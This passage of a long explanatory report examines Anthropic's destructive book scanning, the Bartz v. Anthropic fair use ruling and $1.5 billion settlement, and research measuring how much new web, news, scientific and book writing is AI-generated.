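| Books per machine per shift | about 205 | about 23 |
| Machines for 500,000 books in six months | 19 | 168 |
| Machines for two million books in six months | 75 | 673 |

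The comparison overstates the cameras' output because it assumes they are never idle, and it leaves out the labour of cutting. It still supports Huxiu's statement, given without figures, that cutting books and feeding the pages through a scanner is far more efficient than scanning them in a V-shaped cradle.

The camera method could still have met Anthropic's deadline. Google has scanned more than 40 million books. Even averaged over the 22 years from 2004 to 2026, that is about 900,000 every six months, within the range Anthropic asked for. But Google built up to that rate with specially designed equipment and dozens of partner libraries, while Anthropic could hire an existing scanning business and start at once.

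If an operator earns $25 an hour, turning a book's pages for the cameras for 21 minutes costs $8.75 in labour. With a feeder, the same operator handles a book in a little over two minutes, for about $1. Over two million books, using cameras instead of feeders would add roughly $15 million in labour. Somers reports an estimate that Google spent $400 million on its first 25 million books, or $16 each with everything included.

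An extra $15 million is a lot for a project that cost tens of millions of dollars, but Anthropic could have afforded it. Alsup put the company's annual revenue at more than $1 billion. Anthropic would also have had to store, sell or give away two million books, and keeping or reselling the originals would have weakened the legal argument that each scan merely replaced a paper copy.

Borrowing books from libraries, as Google did, would have saved the cost of buying them. But it would have meant negotiating with each library, the kind of work Turvey had orders to avoid. A library might also have asked for a copy of the scans, as Google's partners did, or objected to a company using its collection to train a commercial product.

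Harvard University later showed that scans made this way can serve as training data. In June 2025 it released Institutional Books, a dataset of 983,004 public-domain volumes that Google had scanned from Harvard Library's collection. The dataset contains about 242 billion tokens, or roughly 246,000 per book. That is nearly twice as many as in a 100,000-word English novel, partly because many of the books are long scholarly works or are in other languages, which tokenisers often break into smaller pieces. Harvard's team had to process the text produced by character recognition to make it more usable.

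Institutional Books could not have replaced Project Panama, because it came out more than a year after Anthropic hired Turvey and most of its books are old enough to be out of copyright. A developer who wants a chatbot to write like a contemporary novelist or explain recent science needs newer books. Harvard's example is more relevant to the old titles that Anthropic bought. Google or a library already had non-destructive scans of some of those, although Anthropic would have needed access to them.

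The claim that Anthropic chose destructive scanning because it was the fastest and cheapest option is therefore plausible, but it needs qualifying. Downloading pirated books had been faster and free, so destructive scanning was at most the fastest and cheapest of the methods Anthropic thought it could defend in court for getting millions of recent books. The motive is also inferred from the economics. No Anthropic document quoted in the court orders compares destructive with non-destructive scanning, and the prices in the scanning proposal remain sealed.

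## June 2025 to July 2026: the fair use ruling and the settlement

In August 2024, six months after Anthropic hired Turvey, the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued the company in federal district court in San Francisco. They accused it of pirating their books for its library and copying them again to train its models. Companies that Bartz and Johnson had set up to market their work soon joined the case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*.

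The authors hoped to represent many other copyright owners in two proposed classes, one for books Anthropic had pirated and another for books it had bought, scanned and used in training. Before Alsup decided on either class, Anthropic asked him for an early ruling on fair use. He issued his order on 23 June 2025, and each side won part of it. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, called it the first substantive decision on how fair use applies to generative AI in *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case*.

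### Three uses and four factors

Section 107 of the Copyright Act gives judges four factors to consider:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Fiction gets more protection than factual writing, and unpublished work gets more than published work.
3. How much of the work the user copied, judged mainly against the purpose of the copying.
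4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

A judge weighs the factors together, so a use can be fair even if one of them counts against it. Someone who copies a book for several purposes needs a justification for each. Anthropic argued that its only purpose was training. Alsup disagreed, and in his order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California he assessed three uses separately.

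| Factor | Copies used in training | Purchased books converted to digital | Pirated library copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | For fair use | Strongly for | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Slightly against | Against |
| Amount copied | For | For | Against |
| Effect on the market | For | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair | Fair | Not fair |

Alsup called training "quintessentially transformative", meaning that it used the copied text for a new purpose: to produce a model that could write something new. The authors argued that training a model is like teaching a person to read and write, and that they had a right to refuse permission for it. Alsup accepted the comparison but thought it supported Anthropic's case. He reasoned that people may have to pay for a book, but nobody should have to pay again each time they remember it or draw on it in their own writing.

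The plaintiffs also relied on *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, in which a federal judge in Delaware had ruled against Ross for training a legal search tool on a competitor's material. Alsup answered that Ross's tool did the same job as the product it copied from and did not write anything new.

Anthropic had copied whole books, which normally counts against fair use. Alsup gave this little weight because he cared more about how much of a book reaches the public in a form that could replace it. The authors did not claim that Claude had given users any infringing copy of their work.

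Alsup found that every fair use factor weighed against the pirated library copies. Anthropic argued that downloading them was a step towards training and so should also count as fair use. But the company had kept the files as a permanent library, including books it had decided never to train on, and each pirated copy took the place of one it could have bought. Alsup doubted that a company could ever justify pirating a book that was on sale, even if it trained on the file and deleted it immediately, but he did not need to decide that because Anthropic had kept its files. He added that buying a print copy later would not undo the infringement, though it might affect the damages.

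### Why destroying the paper mattered

When Anthropic scanned a purchased book, it threw away the paper and made a digital copy, and these two acts need separate legal grounds.

The first-sale doctrine lets the owner of a lawfully made physical copy resell it, give it away or destroy it without asking the copyright owner. This is why second-hand bookshops need no permission from publishers and authors earn nothing when a used copy is resold. Alsup wrote that Anthropic had bought its books "fair and square" and could dispose of them as it saw fit.

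The doctrine applies equally to a common paperback and to the last surviving copy of a pamphlet. In 1990 Congress gave artists a limited right to prevent the destruction of some paintings and sculptures, but it left books out. Alsup did not ask whether any of the scanned books were rare, and under these rules he had no reason to.

However, the right to dispose of a copy does not include the right to make another. Scanning a book reproduces it, and reproduction is normally the copyright owner's exclusive right. Anthropic therefore needed fair use to cover the scanning, and destroying the originals helped its case.

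Before scanning, Anthropic had one copy of a book, on paper. Afterwards it had one copy, in a PDF file. Nobody outside the company received it. Alsup concluded that Anthropic had replaced a copy it was entitled to keep with a more convenient version of the same copy, which took up less space and which staff could search. He compared this with three earlier cases:

- In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1992), an oil company lost after its scientists photocopied journal articles for their own files. But the judge suggested that copying a purchased article onto microfilm to save space might have been transformative.
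- In the *Sony Betamax* case (1984), the Supreme Court allowed people to record television programmes at home to watch later.
- In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), a federal appeals court in New York allowed Google to scan whole library books so that users could search them and see short extracts.

Alsup noted that the number of copies rose by at least one in each of these. A library that lent a book to Google got it back, and Google kept a digital copy. Anthropic's number of copies stayed the same, so Alsup considered its conversion "even more clearly transformative" than Google's. He put Napster at the other extreme, because users of the music-sharing service turned recordings into files and passed millions of copies to one another.

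The argument would have been weaker if Anthropic had kept the paper, because it would then have had two copies after paying for one. Selling the book after scanning it would have hurt the company's case more, because a new owner would have had the paper while Anthropic still had the text and could have recovered part of its costs.

None of this made destruction a legal requirement. Google returned the original books to library shelves and still won its case, although it had scanned them to help people find books. Anthropic could also have kept the originals and defended the extra copy as necessary for training. Destroying them gave it a simpler defence, and other companies have reason to take note. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in its client summary of the ruling, recommends keeping clear records of the purchase and destruction of originals.

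This complicates Washington Monthly's argument that Anthropic destroyed books because it was fast and cheap. Since June 2025, an American company that scans books has also had a legal reason to destroy them. The ruling can't explain Anthropic's original choice, made more than a year earlier. Anthropic's lawyers may have foreseen the argument, but Alsup quotes no document from 2024 showing that they did.

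### A narrower ground than training

Anthropic wanted Alsup to approve the scanning as part of training. He instead approved it only because it saved space and made the books searchable, which he described as a different and narrower form of transformative use.

Under the ruling, Anthropic's digital copies of any books it scanned but never used in training are lawful because they replaced paper copies. For a book that was used in training, Anthropic needs that argument to justify the library PDF and a second one, that training is itself fair use, to justify every copy made from the PDF. If a higher court accepted Alsup's view of scanning but rejected his view of training, Anthropic could keep its digital library but would need permission to train new models on it.

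Washington Monthly merges Alsup's separate grounds for the scanning and for the training copies. Gonzalez writes that, according to Alsup, destructively scanning texts into an internal archive "for training AI models" is transformative, and he supports this with Alsup's comparison of Anthropic's models to a reader who hopes to become a writer. That comparison concerns only the training copies, and Alsup had expressly refused to justify the scanning by its connection to training.

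The essay still correctly reports that Alsup approved both steps, but it omits that the destruction of the paper copies was one of his main reasons for doing so. Gonzalez treats the destruction as evidence of Anthropic's attitude to books, and the court's approval as a separate fact. He also calls the win recent, though the ruling was almost fourteen months old when his essay appeared.

### The authors' objections

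The authors objected that Anthropic should have paid for digital copies if it wanted them. Publishers sell print, ebook and audio rights separately, so buying a used paperback does not include the ebook. Alsup assumed that scanning had cost the authors some ebook sales to Anthropic. He counted this as neutral because, in his view, copyright law does not entitle an owner to charge different buyers different prices for the same book. He took that principle from a 2013 Supreme Court case about cheap foreign editions of textbooks.

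The Authors Guild thought this conflicted with two decisions of the federal appeals court in New York, neither of which Alsup discusses. *Capitol Records v. ReDigi* (2018) concerned an online market for used music files. ReDigi's software deleted a song from the seller's computer piece by piece as it copied the song to the company's server, so two complete copies never existed at once. The court still held that ReDigi had made an unlawful reproduction. *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024) concerned a non-profit library that scanned print books and lent out the digital versions. The court rejected the library's argument that lending one digital copy for each print copy on its shelves was fair use.

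*ReDigi* is harder to reconcile with Alsup's reasoning, because there too one copy replaced another. Judge Pierre Leval wrote that decision, as well as the *Texaco* and *Google* opinions that Alsup drew much of his support from. But ReDigi sold the new copies to other people and the Internet Archive lent its copies to the public, so both competed with publishers for customers. Anthropic kept its scans inside the company, and Alsup relied heavily on that. The New York court's decisions do not bind judges in California, though a California appeals panel would probably have considered them carefully.

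The Guild's other main legal complaint concerns *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision about a portrait of the musician Prince. The Guild reads it as a warning against letting a transformative purpose decide fair use on its own, and says Alsup did that. But he considered all four fair use factors, and he used *Warhol* to separate Anthropic's library from its training, which hurt the company. The criticism has more force for the training copies, where he relied mainly on the lack of infringing output and the new purpose of the copying under several factors.

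#### The market for licences

The authors also said that training on their books without payment would deprive them of licence fees. Anthropic replied that negotiating with so many owners would cost more than the licences were worth. Alsup had to assume that the authors were right and that a market could develop, but he ruled that they had no legal right to that market.

The Guild objected that the market already existed, and the HarperCollins and Wiley deals of 2024 support that claim. But counting lost licence fees as market harm is legally circular. An author loses a fee only if the company needed a licence, and it needed one only if the training was not fair use, which is the question before the judge. Courts have sometimes counted such losses where owners were already selling licences for the same use, as in *Texaco*. Alsup thought those cases involved uses that copyright owners had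 a right to control, and that training was not one of them.

Finally, the authors argued that models would flood the market with books competing with theirs. Alsup also assumed this was true. He compared the argument to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing authors, and said copyright law does not protect authors from that sort of competition.

### *Kadrey v. Meta* and market dilution

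Two days later, another judge of the same court, Vince Chhabria, ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. He disagreed with the comparison to schoolchildren because one person using a language model can produce a vast number of competing works in very little time.

Chhabria called the resulting harm market dilution. Suppose a company trains a model on thousands of romance novels, and its customers then use the model to write tens of thousands more. Even if none of the new books copies a plot or a sentence, they may take sales from the human novelists and discourage others from starting to write. Chhabria counted this as market harm under the fourth factor, which he considered the most important, and he expected it to defeat the fair use defence in many cases.

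Meta still won, because the authors had presented almost no evidence that Llama was diluting the market for their books. Chhabria stressed that his ruling applied only to those thirteen authors. He agreed with Alsup that lost fees for licensing books as training data could not count as market harm.

The disagreement matters for Project Panama because buying and destroying a book does not prevent dilution. The harm comes from what the model produces, so it would be the same whether the company had bought, borrowed or stolen its training copy. Under Chhabria's approach, Anthropic might lawfully own and scan a novel and still infringe its copyright by training on it.

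A market dilution claim would be stronger for some books than for others. Bartz could try to show that AI-written thrillers were taking her sales. The owner of a technical manual that went out of print in 1985 would find this much harder, because the book has no new sales to lose. The claim is therefore weakest for many of the old books that concern Washington Monthly. American copyright has expired on books published before 1931, so anyone may scan them or train on them.

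The law firm Banner Witcoff wrote that at least two judges in Northern California had ruled that training on legally acquired books may be fair use. That summary fits Alsup's ruling better than Chhabria's, since Meta had downloaded its books from pirate libraries. Only Alsup ruled on books that a company had bought, scanned and destroyed.

### How far the ruling reaches

Alsup's order is a district court decision, so other judges may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it. Chhabria openly disagreed with part of it. The Authors Guild was confident that an appeals court would reverse the findings on training and format conversion, but the parties settled before an appeals court could rule on them.

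The order also depends on the evidence in the case. Alsup wrote that the authors would have a different case if Claude gave users infringing copies, and that they could still bring it. He would also have treated the scanned library differently if Anthropic had shared it. He did not consider whether the scanning contractors had made extra copies, because neither side raised the point.

He also did not rule on copies that engineers made from the central library for purposes other than training. Hundreds of engineers had access to the library. Alsup found that some had made such copies, but he had too little evidence to judge them, partly because Anthropic had avoided the authors' questions. His approval of purchased books therefore covers only the replacement PDF and the training copies.

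Courts outside the United States apply different rules. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, finding that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that the memorisation itself infringed copyright. Alsup had assumed that Anthropic's models memorised books and still found the training fair, since no infringing text reached users. The Munich ruling concerned lyrics and doesn't settle whether a company may scan a book it has bought, but it shows that Anthropic cannot count on Alsup's reasoning in Europe.

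### Why Anthropic settled

After the fair use ruling, Anthropic faced a trial in December 2025 over the pirated copies. In July 2025 Alsup allowed the authors to represent the owners of books in the LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror downloads. He excluded Books3 because its records made it too hard to identify the books and their owners. The authors had also proposed to represent the owners of scanned books, but that proposal lost its basis when he ruled that scanning the books and training on them were fair use.

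American law allows a court to award a fixed sum for each infringed work, whatever the owner actually lost. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*, the range is $200 to $150,000, with the top of it available where the infringer acted wilfully. The usual minimum is $750. For the 482,460 works eventually on the settlement list, the possible totals would have been

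482,460 × $750 ≈ $362 million, and
482,460 × $150,000 ≈ $72 billion.

The authors also risked losing at trial, or having a huge award overturned on appeal. The two sides agreed terms in August 2025. Alsup gave preliminary approval on 25 September, and Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, held the final hearing on 14 May 2026.

She granted final approval on Monday, 20 July 2026, the date on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Washington Monthly's "late July" is slightly imprecise. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) called it the largest known settlement of an American copyright case.

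### Who gets paid, and how much

To qualify, a book had to be in Anthropic's LibGen or Pirate Library Mirror downloads and have an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number. It also needed a copyright registration made within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. These conditions and the removal of duplicates reduced more than seven million pirated copies to 482,460 works. If the downloads contained about five million different works, as Anthropic had assumed, the settlement pays for roughly one in ten.

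Dividing $1.5 billion by 482,460 gives $3,109 a work before costs. The final payment depends on the deductions and on how many owners claim. By 16 April 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3% of the list. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), from a blog that warns authors about bad deals, reproduced a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan using the amounts in the final order:

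| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund, before interest | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | −$101,561,111 |
| Lawyers' expenses | −$2,635,197 |
| Reserve for administration | −$18,220,000 |
| Awards to the three lead plaintiffs | −$45,000 |
| Left for copyright owners | $1,377,538,692 |
| Divided by 440,490 claimed works | about $3,127 each |

The payment per work is above $3,000 even after costs because the share for unclaimed works goes to the claimed ones. If owners had claimed every work, the payment would have been about $2,855 per work.

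For most trade books still under contract, the author and publisher split the sum evenly by default, so each receives about $1,564. Authors who have recovered their rights from the publisher keep the full amount. Bloomsbury, which has 14,087 titles on the list, could receive around $21 million.

Anthropic paid far more to settle the piracy claims than it spent buying books, more than 15 times as much if Project Panama cost under $100 million. The settlement came to over $3,000 for each pirated work on the list. Most of it will go to authors and publishers, while authors received hardly any of the money Anthropic spent on used books.

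### Were scanned books covered?

The settlement pays for pirated books but not for books that Anthropic only bought and scanned. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), however, owners of listed works give up their claims over Anthropic's downloading, scanning, keeping and use of those works, including for training. The release covers conduct up to 25 August 2025.

Alsup found that Bartz's *The Herd* was in both LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror, and Anthropic later scanned a print copy. If the book is on the list, the settlement pays its owners for the piracy and ends any claim they have over the scan. Anthropic also bought and scanned Bartz's *The Spare Room*, but that novel came out in 2023, after the downloads, so it cannot be on the list. Bartz gets nothing for it, but the settlement leaves her free to sue over it.

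Owners of listed works gave up little at the time by dropping their claims about scanning, because Alsup had already ruled that the scanning was fair use. The concession helped Anthropic more, because it removed the risk that a later court would disagree with him about those books. Anthropic still faces that risk for every other book it scanned.

The agreement expressly gives Anthropic no licence to scan or train on books in future, but it doesn't forbid either. *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), from Lieff Cabraser, one of the two law firms representing the class, stressed that claims arising after 25 August 2025 survive, as do all claims about what Claude produces. If Project Panama continued after that date, its legality depends on the reasoning in Alsup's ruling and on whether other courts accept it.

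Anthropic must also destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror, along with any copies made from them, unless a court order or another legal duty requires it to preserve them. *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors’ Class Action Lawsuit*, an article on a legal news site, notes that Anthropic may keep its scans of purchased books. If Anthropic pirated a novel and later bought and scanned a paper copy, the scan can therefore stay in its central library.

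Anthropic stated in the agreement that it had not trained any commercially released model on any part of the two pirated collections. Like its earlier denial, this statement does not cover Books3. The Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reported that Anthropic was paying after using pirated copies to train Claude, but the settlement does not establish that it trained Claude on them. The settlement ended the case without a trial, and the claims Alsup had left for the jury concerned downloading and keeping the books.

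### Objections and appeals

The court received 54 objections or comments. Many writers thought $3,000 was too little when the law allowed up to $150,000, while others objected to the registration rule or the lawyers' fees. One person asked Martínez-Olguín to stop Anthropic from training on scanned books, and another asked her to order its models deleted. She rejected both requests because they went beyond what the settlement could provide.

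According to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026), the most substantial objections came from people outside the class. Martínez-Olguín declined to consider those, reasoning that the settlement did not affect the objectors' rights. She cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they requested to about $101.6 million.

Owners of 1,802 works had opted out of the settlement in time to keep their right to sue separately. Writer Beware reported that about 100 authors and publishers who opted out had already sued in a group of joined lawsuits. These cases and Cognella's May 2026 suit give other judges a chance to reconsider how Anthropic has used books.

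The settlement drew three appeals in August 2026. Lawyers outside the team appointed for the class filed two, on 19 and 20 August, about fees. Under the agreement, appeals solely about fees do not delay payments to copyright owners. An author in the class filed the third on 31 August, objecting to the fees, the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books. That appeal could delay both the payments and the release of claims, but Anthropic must still pay its instalments into the fund on schedule, with the last due in September 2027. None of the appeals concerns Alsup's finding that Anthropic could lawfully buy a book, scan it and throw the paper away.

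## Since November 2022: how much new writing is made with AI

The lawsuit did not test the claim in Washington Monthly's summary line that Anthropic's technology is making human writing "increasingly hard to find". The phrase could mean that people are writing less, that their work makes up a smaller share of all new text, or that it has become harder to tell from a chatbot's. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 strongly support the claim that the share is falling. They give no sign that people are writing fewer books, though few biomedical papers now appear without some help from AI. The best detection software can distinguish human writing from AI text fairly well, but ordinary readers rarely see a label telling them which they are reading.

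### Classifiers and their errors

Most of these studies use a classifier, a program that scores one document at a time. Engineers train it on texts they know to be human or machine-made, and it learns the patterns of wording that distinguish them. Open Pangram, a free downloadable classifier from Pangram Labs, gives each text a score from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). Researchers choose a cut-off and count every text above it as AI.

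Another tool, Binoculars, needs no labelled examples. It measures how easily one language model can predict a text, then adjusts for how predictable a second model's output would be at the same points. Text that is unusually predictable by this measure probably came from a model.

Every detector misses some AI text and wrongly flags some human text. False positives distort the results most when AI text is uncommon. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran the detector Open Pangram on web pages archived before 2022, when almost nobody was publishing AI text. It flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages. On a standard test set, it caught 72% of the AI-written English texts. The table applies those two rates to 100,000 pages.

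| True share of AI pages | AI pages caught | Human pages wrongly flagged | Share the detector reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 720 | 4,455 | 5.2% |
| 10% | 7,200 | 4,050 | 11.3% |
| 33% | 23,760 | 3,015 | 26.8% |

When 1% of pages contain AI text, the detector reports five times the true share, and 86% of the pages it flags are human. When a third do, it reports too little, because it misses more AI pages than it wrongly flags. A researcher who knows both error rates can correct for this by subtracting the false-positive rate from the reported share and dividing by the gap between the two rates. For the first row that gives

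(5.175% − 4.5%) ÷ (72% − 4.5%) = 1%.

The error rates of AI detectors are hard to know. Visokay and colleagues set the cut-off so that Open Pangram would flag only 1% of the human text in a test collection. On real pages it wrongly flagged several times that share, and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered on particular sites, so page templates may have triggered them.

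### Counting words

Word-frequency methods estimate AI use across a whole collection of documents from the frequency of words that chatbots overuse, such as "delves". They can't determine whether any single document was written with AI. Kobak and colleagues used this approach in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) to estimate that at least 10% of that year's biomedical abstracts had been processed with a language model. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak refined the method in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026).

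They illustrate the method with the ordinary word "these". The share of abstracts containing it followed a steady trend from 2018 to 2022. Had that trend continued, the share would have reached 33% by December 2025, but it was actually 50%. The difference of 17 percentage points is a low minimum estimate of the share of abstracts written with AI, because it leaves out AI-assisted abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway.

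To allow for those, let *β* be the share of abstracts written with AI help. Let *q* be the share of all abstracts that contain the word, *h* the share among human-written ones and *a* the share among AI-assisted ones. Then

*q* = (1 − *β*)*h* + *βa*, so *β* = (*q* − *h*) ÷ (*a* − *h*).

Nobody can observe *a* directly, but it cannot be more than 1. So *β* is at least (0.50 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33), or about 25%.

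An estimate based on a single word is too low, because many AI-assisted abstracts don't contain "these". Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted papers with at least one word from a long list. As the list grows, nearly every AI-assisted paper contains a listed word, so *a* approaches 1 and the minimum approaches the true share. If the list grows too long, nearly every human-written paper also contains a listed word, and the estimate becomes unstable. In simulations where they knew the true share, their estimate came within two percentage points of it.

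The method depends heavily on the trend line. It wrongly counts scientists as AI users if they have picked up a chatbot's vocabulary from reading so much chatbot text, and it misses AI users who delete the telltale words.

### Web pages

Three research teams have measured AI text across the web. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers new pages. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), written for the Pew Research Center, and a study by Visokay and colleagues cover old and new pages together. The latter two studies used Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the public web that AI developers use heavily for training.

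| Study | Pages counted | Sample | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages | Internet Archive, August 2022 to May 2025 | About 35% by mid-2025 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | 490,000 pages, January 2021 to July 2026 | 10% in July 2026 |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with at least 500 characters of main text | 5.1 million pages, January 2019 to August 2026 | 24% in August 2026 (32.8% of English-only pages) |

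The two Common Crawl studies used the same classifier, but their results for English pages differ by a factor of three. Pew used a stricter cut-off, which flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and didn't correct for AI pages the classifier missed. If it caught 72% of them, the corrected share would be about 13%. Pew also appears to have kept pages with very little text, such as menus and login screens. Visokay and colleagues excluded these and other unusable captures, which removed 42% of the archive. If none of that 42% contained AI text, Pew's corrected share would rise to about 22% of the remaining pages. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from Pew's stricter cut-off, which catches fewer lightly edited pages. Between a tenth and a third of English pages seem to contain some AI text, depending on what counts as a page and how much editing counts as AI.

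Pew also found AI text on 35% of the pages in its July 2026 sample that had a publication date after ChatGPT's release. That matches the result of Dolezal and colleagues, but partly by coincidence, because they measured new pages month by month, while Pew's figure covers almost four years of publishing, including 2023, when AI text was much rarer. The share among pages published in July 2026 is therefore probably higher than 35%. The dated pages also may not be typical, since only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date that software can read, according to Pew's methodology.

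Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of web pages with AI text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share varies widely between sites. In August 2026, AI text appeared on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. It was on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites, which are mostly small businesses, local groups and personal pages, and on 11.6% of pages from the few hundred most-linked sites. A developer who wants recent human writing can still find a lot of it on the web by choosing sites carefully.

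### Newspapers, press releases and complaints

In the summer of 2025, 9.1% of newly published American newspaper articles were partly or wholly AI-written, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran 186,507 articles from 1,528 papers through Pangram's commercial detector. The rate was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Weather reports had the highest rate of any topic.

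False positives barely affect this result. An outside test of the detector found that it wrongly flagged 0.08% of human texts. At that rate, about 150 of the roughly 17,000 articles it flagged here would be human-written. But some of the study's authors work for Pangram Labs, and most of the recent research on web pages, news and books relies on one of the company's detectors. A flaw shared by these detectors would distort many of these figures. As a check, Russell and colleagues ran a rival detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 of the articles, and the two detectors agreed on 88%.

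Liang and colleagues applied a word-frequency method to other kinds of everyday writing, in a study that forms a chapter of *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). They estimated that by late 2024, language models had written or revised about 18% of the text in consumer complaints about financial companies, up to 24% in corporate press releases and nearly 14% in United Nations press releases. These are shares of text, whereas most other studies count documents that contain any AI text. Liang and colleagues thought growth had levelled off by 2024. The later web figures suggest that any pause was short, or limited to the kinds of writing they studied.

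### Scientific papers

Biomedical papers have the highest measured rate of AI-assisted writing. Holzwarth and colleagues analyzed 1.19 million open-access papers and estimated that 77% of those published in 2025 showed signs of it, rising to 89% in December. In passages of equal length from December's papers, they found AI use in 68% of those from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections.

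A classifier gives a far lower figure. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) covers 7,251 medical articles. The classifier flagged none of those from January 2022 and 11.3% of those from March 2025. The two studies used different sets of articles and measured different things. The classifier flags text that reads as if a machine wrote it, while word counts can pick up a paper whose author wrote every paragraph and then asked a chatbot to tidy the English.

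Much of the AI use in science may be tidying of that sort. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated the 2025 rate at 37% for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for papers from other countries, with Britain at 28% and South Korea at 85%. A figure of 89% therefore doesn't mean that chatbots write nine in ten papers.

### Books

Amazon released about 100,000 new English-language ebooks a month in 2022 and more than 300,000 a month in late 2025. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, the economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) used Pangram's detector to test 1,000-word previews of 48,193 ebooks from 2020 to 2025. The share containing AI text was close to zero until the end of 2022. It reached 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and more than 60% during 2025.

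The detector's result is close to an estimate made without it. If people had kept publishing at the 2022 rate and AI accounted for all the growth, AI books would make up 200,000 of 300,000 monthly releases, or 67%.

AI use was lower in a sample of self-published genre fiction, such as romances and thrillers. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the full text of 14,419 ebooks published between January 2023 and March 2026. A fifth had AI text in more than 25% of the book, another 17% had a smaller amount, and 63% had none. The sample includes books from early 2023, when AI books were still rare, and excludes non-fiction, where Reimers and Waldfogel found the highest rates, in travel and computing books. All such figures call for caution because a detector's accuracy varies sharply with how the author used AI (*Is This Book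 AI-Generated?*, 2026).

AI books also take a smaller share of readers than of titles. In the genre-fiction sample, books with substantial AI text made up a fifth of titles but 12% of sales over roughly the first three months. But their share of quarterly sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. This is the kind of evidence of market dilution that Judge Chhabria found missing in *Kadrey v. Meta*, and Chakrabarty and colleagues, who include the Columbia Law School copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, present it that way.

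These findings are weak evidence about the books Anthropic bought. Reimers and Waldfogel describe the surge as largely digital and centred on Amazon, with much of it coming from newcomers. In the eight narrow categories where they could follow authors over time, AI text appeared in more than 40% of releases by people who first published after 2022, and in about 10% of those by authors who had published before. A 2024 hardback from an established publisher is probably much less likely to contain AI text than an average new ebook, though neither study measured such books separately. Still, in 2026 Hachette cancelled a horror novel, *Shy Girl*, after an outside analysis found that AI had written most of it.

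### Are people writing less?

If 60% of 300,000 monthly ebooks contain AI text, 120,000 do not. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the ebook research, gives about the same number for all monthly releases in late 2022. Reimers and Waldfogel conclude that the output of human-written books has been stable. In a later version of the paper, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, they add that established authors have released more books since chatbots arrived while keeping up their output of books without AI. The detector checked only previews, so some books it classified as human-written may contain AI text further on. Even so, the figures don't suggest that people have stopped writing books.

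Whether the supply of new human writing has fallen in biomedicine depends on what counts as human writing. If 89% of biomedical papers had AI help in December 2025, far fewer are now written without it, because journals do not publish nine times as many papers as before. But a person still did the research behind most of the AI-assisted papers, and many of their authors probably wrote a full draft themselves, so the supply of text with human ideas in it may have fallen very little.

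Nobody has a comparable count for the web. The number of usable pages in a Common Crawl snapshot ranges from 1.1 to 2.1 billion, depending partly on how its operators run the crawl, so a change in that number does not show whether people are posting more or less.

### Telling human writing apart

Publishers and authors seldom say when they have used AI. Russell and colleagues checked 200 of the newspaper articles that the detector had flagged and found a disclosure in seven. None of the 14,419 genre-fiction ebooks had a disclosure about whether it contained AI text. Amazon requires authors to report AI-generated content but does not share this information with customers.

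This leaves people to argue over detector scores. In October 2026, days after the award, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI. The score cannot settle the dispute, since even a very accurate detector is occasionally wrong and nobody can inspect how the author worked.

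Detectors are more useful to someone sorting text in bulk. Visokay and colleagues tried Pangram's newest commercial model on 20,100 pages from before 2022, and it flagged two. Judging by their figures, the model missed about 13% of AI texts on the test set where Open Pangram missed 28%. Suppose a developer used the commercial model to filter 10,000 new ebooks, of which 6,000 contain AI text. At those rates, it would remove about 5,220 of the AI books and keep almost all of the 4,000 human ones. The 780 or so AI books it missed would make up about 16% of what was left.

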